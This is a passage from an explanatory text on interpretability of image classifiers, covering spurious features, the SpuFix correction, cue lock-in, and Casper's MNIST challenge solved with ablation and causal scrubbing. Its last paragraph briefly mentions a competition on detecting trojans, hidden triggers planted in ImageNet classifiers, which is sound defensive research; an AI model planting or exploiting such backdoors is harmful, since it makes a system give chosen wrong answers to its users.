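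We can't tell from the photographs how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers selected them partly for being misclassified, so feeders that caused no errors were less likely to be included. The photographs also don't isolate the feeder's effect, because a picture of a feeder also shows a garden, and nobody has compared it with a picture of the same garden without the feeder. Many of the OpenImages pictures retrieved using the hummingbird component showed red flowers, and the researchers had to search Flickr for feeders. Parts of these feeders imitate flowers, so "feeder" may be too narrow a name for what the component responds to.

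Neuhaus and colleagues compared classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the chance that the classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random test picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture showing only the spurious property. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier always ranks the hummingbirds higher, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows averages over the 100 classes, and its last column gives the AUC after a correction called SpuFix.

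| Network | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G, first trained on other large collections | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The AUC is low if a classifier gives high scores to feeders or low scores to real hummingbirds. The first network in the table is wrong on over 40% of ordinary test pictures, so spurious properties alone don't explain its AUC of 0.630.

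The two ConvNeXt-L rows make a fairer comparison. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised the AUC from 0.803 to 0.910, while accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The improvement was uneven, and "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

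### Removing the property's contribution

SpuFix works by subtracting what the spurious components add to a logit:

$$z_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

$S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. In the two-feature example, if component 1 is spurious, SpuFix lowers the logit by 2.24. If the component's contribution were −1 on another picture, SpuFix would not change the logit. SpuFix doesn't require retraining the network or labeling more pictures.

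The researchers found the components in one network, but the correction can be transferred to others. For each spurious component, they looked for a direction in the other network's weighted features that rose and fell with the component over the class's training pictures. They then removed that direction's positive contributions in the same way. In the table, the AUC rises for every network, but mostly by small amounts. The gain is 0.133 for the original network and only 0.003 for the second ConvNeXt-L.

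Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and by at most 0.1 points for the large modern networks. Neuhaus and colleagues don't regard the 0.6-point drop as purely a loss, because the object is often cropped out of test pictures of "balance beam" and "puck", so a classifier that answers correctly may be relying on the surroundings.

SpuFix also connects the two meanings of "causal". It changes numbers in the last layer, and the photographs can then be used to test whether the change affects how the classifier responds to a property. If photographs of feeders get lower hummingbird scores relative to those of real hummingbirds, the removed components carried at least some of the feeder's effect.

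*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) combined the two kinds of test for a feature deeper inside a network. It used sparse autoencoders to break each layer of a vision transformer into sparse features. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious properties, the researchers took one picture containing the property and traced which sparse features mattered most for the class's logit minus the average logit over all classes. In a picture of a freight car, a late feature for "freight car" drew on earlier ones for graffiti, containers and wheels.

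They removed the one sparse feature that represented the spurious property, such as graffiti, and ran the AUC test:

| | ImageNet accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One spurious feature removed per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

One feature, found from one picture, accounted for most of the improvement that SpuFix achieved using all the training pictures of each class. The study calls SpuFix an upper bound, but neither method guarantees that SpuFix will do better. The result is good evidence that these sparse features carried part of the spurious properties' effect, but it comes from only seven classes, all of which already had a known problem. The features were also in intermediate layers, so their weights can't simply be read as those of final-layer features can.

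### What else an edit changes

Each way of changing a picture can alter more than the intended property. Singla and Feizi decided against filling regions with black because networks that haven't been trained on such pictures may react to the black itself. They chose mild noise because it keeps the picture recognisable. But a person can still see the water through the noise, so the test measures the effect of disturbing the water, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

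Neuhaus and colleagues object to masks in general. A mask that follows the object's edge leaves a hole with the object's shape, which may be enough to recognise it. A rectangular box avoids this but can hide much of the scene. Their own photographs contain no editing marks, but they aren't matched pairs, so a photograph of a feeder and one of a hummingbird differ in many ways.

Datasets made by pasting objects onto backgrounds allow cleaner edits. Wang and Lu (2026) used two of them, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, in *Inference Dynamics*. In Waterbirds, the same cut-out bird can be put on a new background without changing any pixel inside it. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars. Each picture has a background and an additional object, and in training each of these matches the type of car 95% of the time. Because the background is a separate layer, they could remove the additional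 object and restore exactly what was behind it.

In an ordinary photograph, the object and background have to be separated before either can be changed alone. For a dataset of dogs in various surroundings, Wang and Lu had two programs outline the dog and continued only if the outlines overlapped by at least 80%. They took a new background from another picture, used a generative model to fill in the area where that picture's dog had been, and rejected the result if a detector still found an animal. They also limited how much the preserved part of the picture could change. They inspected 100 pairs for each type of edit and revised the method if more than 5% had visible faults.

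Such checks find faults that a person or another program can detect, but the classifier may react to something subtler, such as a faint change along the edge of the bird. A sham edit tests for this by putting the picture through the same editing process without changing the property, for example by replacing one lake with another. If the score changes as much as it does when land replaces the lake, the editing itself is probably responsible.

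Making the change gradually gives another check. Suppose an editor turns water into grass in five equal steps, and the duck's lead starts at 3. If the lead depended on the amount of water, we would expect it to fall steadily, to 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. If it instead fell to 0.8 after the first step, when most of the water is still there, and then stayed at 0.8, a side effect of the editing would be a better explanation. A gradual edit can still change two things together, such as the water and its reflection on the bird, and a steady fall would not show which of them the lead depends on.

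Even a flawless edit has to replace the property with something. Suppose that a water background adds 1 to the lead of "waterbird", a land background subtracts 1, and plain grey leaves it unchanged. Replacing water with land then lowers the lead by 2, which is the effect of having water instead of land. Replacing water with grey lowers it by 1, which is the effect of having water instead of nothing recognisable. Ablation involves the same choice of baseline. Wang and Lu mostly replaced a background with one of the opposite kind, and compared this with using backgrounds chosen regardless of the bird's class.

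### Does a classifier keep using what has been removed?

Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which deleting a visual cue (the background or the additional object) lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5. The claim in their paper's subtitle, that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is about removing the cue later, from the network's internal activations.

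They ran the network on both the original picture and the edited copy. Then they ran it on the original again, stopped at layer $l$, and replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the edited copy. The rest of the network continued from there. They measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')}$$

Here $z_c^{(l)}$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the original logit is 5 and the edited picture gives 3. A replacement that gives 3.2 has a $W_l$ of 0.9, because it lowers the logit by 90% as much as the edit does. One that gives 4.8 has a $W_l$ of 0.1. The cue is considered "locked in" from the point where $W_l$ is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row, counting only the layers where a replacement was made.

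| Dataset | Network | Pictures with lock-in | Typical depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

The depth is the median share of the network that the picture has passed through. For UrbanCars, each picture can count twice, once for the background and once for the additional object. Before lock-in, the difference between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's position. The explanation is that later layers copy information about the cue to other places, where it can still affect the final answer.

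Some lock-in is unavoidable in a vision transformer. A standard ViT-B/16 computes its answer from one extra list of numbers, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. Wang and Lu never replaced this token, so replacing the activations for every patch of the picture after the last block would have no effect on the answer. The informative finding is how early lock-in happens.

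In ResNet-50, the last layer makes it possible to work out what a low $W_l$ means. The logit is the average of the class activation map plus the bias, so after the last convolutional block

$$W_{\text{last}} = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{cue}} \big[M_c(u) - M'_c(u)\big]}{\sum_{u} \big[M_c(u) - M'_c(u)\big]}$$

$M_c$ and $M'_c$ are the class maps for the original and edited images, and the sum in the numerator covers only the positions that belong to the cue. $W_{\text{last}}$ is therefore the share of the change in the class map that lies over the background.

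Take a map with three background positions and one bird position:

| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 | Bird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| New background | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 2 |

The new background lowers the logit by 2, but only 0.6 of the total change of 8 lies over the background, so $W_{\text{last}}$ is 0.075. Almost all of the background's effect comes through the position over the bird, where the filters have receptive fields large enough to include the surroundings.

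The reported rates for ResNet-50 are surprisingly high. Wang and Lu counted a position as background if at least a quarter of it was background, so they left out only positions that were more than three quarters bird. If a bird is too small to fill more than three quarters of any position, $W_{\text{last}}$ must be exactly 1. Either most of the birds were large enough, or control returned in the last blocks for many pictures, which the definition of lock-in allows. The rates also depend on the size of the replaced region. Enlarging it moved lock-in to later layers, although lock-in remained common.

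The pattern doesn't seem to come from one kind of edit. It didn't appear in activations from sham-edited pictures, and two ways of choosing the new background gave similar depths for the same picture (rank correlation 0.79 over 2,312 pairs). A remaining weakness is that both the selection of pictures and $W_l$ use only one class's logit. If a new background lowered the logits of "waterbird" and "landbird" equally, the picture would pass the test for reliance even though the decision between them hadn't changed.

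#### Decodable, relied on and withdrawable

Wang and Lu's discussion separates three things that one might mean by saying that a network "still has" the background:

- The background is *decodable* at a layer if another classifier can work it out from the activations there.
- The network *relies on* the background if changing it in the picture changes the output.
- The background is *withdrawable* at a layer if replacing the activations at its original position undoes its effect on the output.

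A network can have any of these without the others. Refitting the last layer on balanced Waterbirds pictures makes the weights rely much less on the background, but the background is still decodable from the unchanged features. In the four-position example, the classifier relies on the background, but the background is no longer withdrawable after the last block. Even after a property is erased so that a linear classifier can't decode it, the network may still rely on it, because the property's effect may already have spread or may take a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

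To correct a network, Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to choose a layer for each picture and rebuild the activations there as if the cue were absent. For 83% to 91% of the pictures with lock-in, depending on the dataset and network, this worked best at a layer before lock-in. On Waterbirds, the method's accuracy on the worst group averaged 93.8% over the two kinds of network, compared with 89.8% for refitting the last layer and 75.8% for ordinary training. Unlike refitting, the method needs a mask of the cue in every new picture.

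Once the network has averaged its feature maps into final-layer features, those features no longer have positions, so the background can't be removed by location. Removing its influence at that point requires changing the features or their weights.

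## A worked case: explaining a small digit classifier from its last layer

Nobody knows exactly what rule an ImageNet classifier has learned, so an explanation of it can't be checked against the truth. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set up a small case where it can. He made up a rule that puts about half of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in class 0 and the rest in class 1. He trained a small convolutional network on these labels, published it and challenged others to recover the rule by studying the network's internals.

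In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explained that researchers who reverse-engineer networks often choose problems that suit their methods, so he wanted to give them one they hadn't chosen. Participants had the images but not the labels. Casper told them that the network classified 95.58% of test images correctly and that one sentence could describe the rule. He also gave them a picture of a handwritten 1 as a clue. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge within about three months, and Heimersheim described the solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023).

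### Two arms and a corner

The network has two convolutional layers, a dense layer that turns 400 numbers into 200 features, and a last layer that turns the 200 features into two logits. Because of the extra dense layer, no feature belongs to a single filter, as in VGG. With only two classes, a feature's influence on the decision depends on one difference, its class 1 weight minus its class 0 weight.

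Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first applied principal component analysis to the features. Two components accounted for roughly 90% of the variance. The images formed a V when plotted along these components, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms.

The plot shows only an association, because PCA ignores the last layer's weights. A direction in which the features hardly vary can still affect the decision if its weights are large. The next step was to use the weights to find the direction that changes the logit difference most. This direction lined up with the axis of the V, so the last layer separates the corner from the arms.

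The V makes sense if the rule treats both ends of a scale alike. Suppose that $s$ measures how much an image resembles something, and that class 0 covers the values between −1 and 1. No weight and bias on $s$ alone can produce this rule, because a weighted sum that is high at one end of the scale is low at the other. But a network can compute two features from $s$:

$$f_+ = \max(0,\; s-1), \qquad f_- = \max(0,\; -1-s)$$

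The sum of $f_+$ and $f_-$ is zero throughout the middle and positive at both ends, so equal weights and a slightly negative bias are enough to separate the ends from the middle. On a plot of $f_+$ against $f_-$, the middle values all fall at one corner and each end of the scale forms an arm. If the two ends are equally common and equally far from the middle, both classes have the same average $s$, so comparing averages would miss the pattern.

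The weights were consistent with this. Every feature with a noticeable effect pushed the decision towards class 1, and the classifier predicted class 0 when none of them was active.

To learn what the two arms represented, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn optimised images to raise the logit difference and the directions in the plot, without a clear result. Optimising an image for each of the 200 features worked better. Many looked like a white 1 on black, and others like a black 1 on white. They therefore tried Casper's clue, which landed at the far end of one arm. The clue's inverse, with each pixel's value subtracted from 1, lay along the other arm.

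These steps suggest a name for the features but don't show that it is correct, because optimised images can mislead. Running the inverted clue through the network tests a change to the input, but every pixel changes at once, so many descriptions of the difference would fit the result.

By trial and error, they arrived at a score that multiplies each pixel of the image, $x_i$, by the matching pixel of the clue, $c_i$, minus 0.5:

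$$S = \sum_i x_i\,(c_i - 0.5)$$

The network puts an image in class 0 if $S$ is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. The solution's summary mistakenly gives "class 0" for both outcomes. Of the 60,000 images, about 17,000 are in class 1 because they resemble the clue and about 14,000 because they resemble its inverse. The remaining 29,000 are in class 0.

The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and the score $S$ was closely related to an image's position along the V. Both results are again associations, the first between the score and the network's answers and the second between the score and the features. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought that the network's errors could plausibly explain the other 3.8%, or about 2,300 images. This is reasonable, because even a perfect copy of Casper's rule would agree with the network only as often as the network is right. But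 the rule doesn't account for the network's mistakes, as a full explanation of the network would.

### Ablating the two groups

The explanation divides the 200 features into 48 that detect images like the clue, 31 that detect images like its inverse, and 121 that do nothing. It predicts that removing the 31 inverse features will affect only images that resemble the inverse.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried setting these features to zero. This moved almost all images to class 1, because the inverse features rest below zero when they detect nothing, so zero was already a partial detection. A simplified version of the network reproduces the problem. Let each group be a single feature with a weight difference of 1, and let the bias be 1:

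| Image | "1" feature | Inverse feature | Logit difference | Inverse feature set to 0 | Inverse feature set to its minimum, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the clue | 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| In between | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 (changed) | −1 |
| Like the inverse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 (changed) |

Setting the feature to zero changes the answer for the image in between and leaves the inverse image in class 1. Someone who trusted this result would reject a correct explanation. Setting the feature to its minimum changes the answer only for the image where the explanation predicts a change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state which replacement value they chose.

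The solution's list of layers has a ReLU between the 200 features and the logits, which would turn any negative value into zero. But the ablation results make sense if the last layer received the negative values, so the list probably doesn't describe the network exactly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then set each group to its minimum over the dataset. On images similar to the inverse, removing the 31 inverse features reduced agreement with the original answers to 50%, while removing the 48 "1" features had almost no effect. On images similar to the clue, the effects were reversed. Each group served as a control for the other, so it is unlikely that removing any few dozen features would have done the same damage. Removing whole groups also avoided the problem of redundancy.

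The explanation predicts an agreement of about 50%, and it doesn't mean that the network was guessing. If the images were split near the middle of the scale, each half contained about as many images from class 1 as from class 0. A network that can no longer detect the inverse puts the whole affected half in class 0 and is right about half the time.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests one part of an explanation at a time. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the whole explanation at once. The method is based on the idea that an explanation implies which numbers inside a network are interchangeable. If the explanation is right, swapping those numbers shouldn't change the network's behaviour.

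Suppose that an explanation claims that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check. While the network processes the first input, one should therefore be able to replace that part's activation with its activation on the second. If the explanation claims that another part doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input at all. The procedure works backwards from the output:

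1. Write the explanation as a diagram of simple computations, and match each one to a part of the network.
2. For each part that feeds into the output, pick a random input on which the explanation gives that part the same value, and use it in place of the original input.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into that one, and continue back to the input.
4. For every part that the explanation leaves out, use a random input.
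5. Compare the network's performance with its performance before the swaps.

Redwood Research preferred swapping activations over setting them to zero or their mean, because swapped values keep their usual range and variation and lose only their connection with the current input.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed only one round of swaps because their explanation concerned the last layer. They replaced the 121 unused features with their values on random images. If an image didn't resemble the clue, they took its "1" features from any other image that didn't. If it did, they took them from an image with nearly the same score $S$. They swapped the inverse features by the corresponding rule.

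The simplified network shows why this test is demanding. For the image in between, the test can take the "1" feature from an image like the inverse, where it is 0, and the inverse feature from an image like the clue, where it is −2. Both donors belong to class 1, but the logit difference is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so the explanation predicts class 0. A vaguer explanation, such as "the features encode the class", would allow swaps only within a class. If all 200 values came from the same donor, that explanation would pass every time without showing how the network works.

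With all the swaps made at once, the network gave the same answer as before on 93% to 94% of images. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched on about 50%. The match rate barely depended on how close the scores had to be, and fell below 93% only when the allowed difference was more than 1%. Heimersheim concluded that about 6% of the network's behaviour didn't fit the explanation. Much of this probably comes from the 3.8% of images on which the rule and the network already disagreed, because the rule would choose the wrong donors for them.

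Counting changed answers was also a better measure than comparing accuracies, which can stay the same while many answers change.

The original method permits a swap only when the values are exactly equal. Here we also allow swaps between nearly equal scores, because two digits will rarely have exactly the same $S$. Redwood Research recognised this difficulty with continuous quantities and had experimented with a more general version.

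A more serious limit is that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps. Even if the properties are only highly correlated, an explanation that names the wrong one can pass. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for understanding networks, makes the same criticism and adds that the method depends heavily on the hypothesis someone brings to it. In Casper's network, the explanation passed even though its formula wasn't the one he had used.

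### The recovered rule and the true one

Casper's rule used the sum of the absolute differences between an image's pixels and the clue's, called the L1 distance. Images at a small or large distance were in class 1, and those at a medium distance were in class 0.

This turns out to be almost the same rule. Assume that each pixel of the clue is either 0 or 1, and that each pixel of the image is between 0 and 1. Where $c_i = 0$, the difference $|x_i - c_i|$ is $x_i$. Where $c_i = 1$, it is $1 - x_i$. One expression covers both cases:

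$$|x_i - c_i| = c_i - 2x_i\,(c_i - 0.5)$$

Adding up the pixels gives

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\,(c_i - 0.5) = C - 2S$$

$C$, the total brightness of the clue, is the same for every image, so the distance falls by 2 whenever $S$ rises by 1. A medium range of distances therefore corresponds to a medium range of $S$.

The limits must be on the same scale before they can be compared. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, $S$ could never be below −392. The published limits are below that, so they must come from pixel values between 0 and 255. Dividing them by 255 gives −67.9 and −30.4, so class 0 covers distances from about $C + 61$ to $C + 136$.

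The clue is a real handwritten digit with some grey pixels along its edges, so the two rules can differ slightly. Where both $x_i$ and $c_i$ are grey, the formula overstates the distance by

$$2\,\min(x_i, c_i)\,\big(1 - \max(x_i, c_i)\big)$$

This error is at most 0.5, when both pixels are exactly 0.5, and it is zero if either pixel is fully black or white. If 30 of the clue's pixels were grey, the total error would be at most 15 and usually much less, while the range for class 0 is 75 wide. Only images near the edge of the range could change class.

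If the clue were purely black and white, the two rules would give the same label to every possible image, so asking which one the network "really" uses would only be asking how it calculates the label. Correlated properties usually differ more than this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks built to classify whether a selected digit in an image of coloured digits is large. In the images available to an auditor, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour give the same label to all of these images, but they would give different labels to a large green digit.

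#### Does the network look for a 1?

The formula also raises doubts about the names of the two groups. Let $T$ be the total brightness of an image, or its "ink", and let $O$ be the ink that falls on the clue's stroke. For a black and white clue, $S = O - T/2$. Suppose that the clue has 60 white pixels. The rule then gives these answers for some made-up images:

| Image | Total ink | Ink on the clue's stroke | $S$ | L1 distance | Class |
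|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clue itself | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| A blank image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| A thin 7 | 60 | 10 | −20 | 100 | 1 |
| An ordinary 5 | 110 | 10 | −45 | 150 | 0 |
| A thick 0 | 160 | 0 | −80 | 220 | 1 |

The blank image and the thin 7 are on the same side as the clue because they have little ink elsewhere, although neither looks like a 1. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so at least 10,000 of the 17,000 images on the clue's side must also show something other than a 1. Similarly, the image at the far end of the inverse arm was a 0, which can have a lot of ink around an empty middle.

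"Has little ink away from this stroke" therefore describes the clue's side better than "looks like a 1". Editing images could test this. Each unit of ink away from the stroke lowers $S$ by 0.5, so erasing about 30 such units from the 5 in the table should move it into class 1. Adding about 46 should also do so, from the other end of the range. If the network responded to the shape of a 1, thinning a 5 shouldn't have this effect. The ablations and swaps can't replace this test, because they change the features and not the image. They also don't explain how the convolutional layers calculate the score.

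### A toy problem with a hint

Casper called the solution a clear win for this kind of research and found the causal scrubbing result its most compelling evidence. He regretted giving the clue, although he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the challenge without it. The clue was the exact image used in the secret rule, so it revealed much of the property that the features respond to, which is usually the hardest thing to find. Someone explaining a bird classifier would have to find that property without such a clue.

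The clue also let one person find the rule by experimenting only with the network's inputs and outputs, so finding the rule doesn't show that anyone needed to inspect the last layer. Inspection added an account of how the layer combines two groups of features to apply the rule. Several other people who tried Casper's challenges got stuck, so the task wasn't trivial.

Casper described his challenges as "completely toy". The network had two classes and 200 features, most of them unused, and two directions captured nearly all of the features' variation. Casper also designed the labels to follow a simple rule. In a second challenge, he trained a small transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of the transformer's calculation but argued that recovering the rule from it was infeasible. The transformer seemed to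 label each pair by interpolating from nearby training pairs. An accurate network may therefore not contain a compact version of the rule that produced its labels.

Explanations of larger networks have done less well under causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's most detailed explanation of a small transformer that checks parentheses scored 72%, on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when its answers are shuffled among the inputs. The scale is based on the network's loss, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 94% of answers preserved. One of the method's developers later wrote that he was unsure how to interpret such numbers and thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size.

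*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, to make the parts responsible for a behaviour easier to isolate. Its explanations still did not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which had proved much harder to meet than mean ablation in early tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the part of a network identified as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

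Casper and his colleagues followed the toy challenges with a competition on ImageNet classifiers containing trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Entrants had to produce images that would help people recognise the triggers. With the best earlier method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. The competition ended in March 2024 with four successful entries, one of which set a new record, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.
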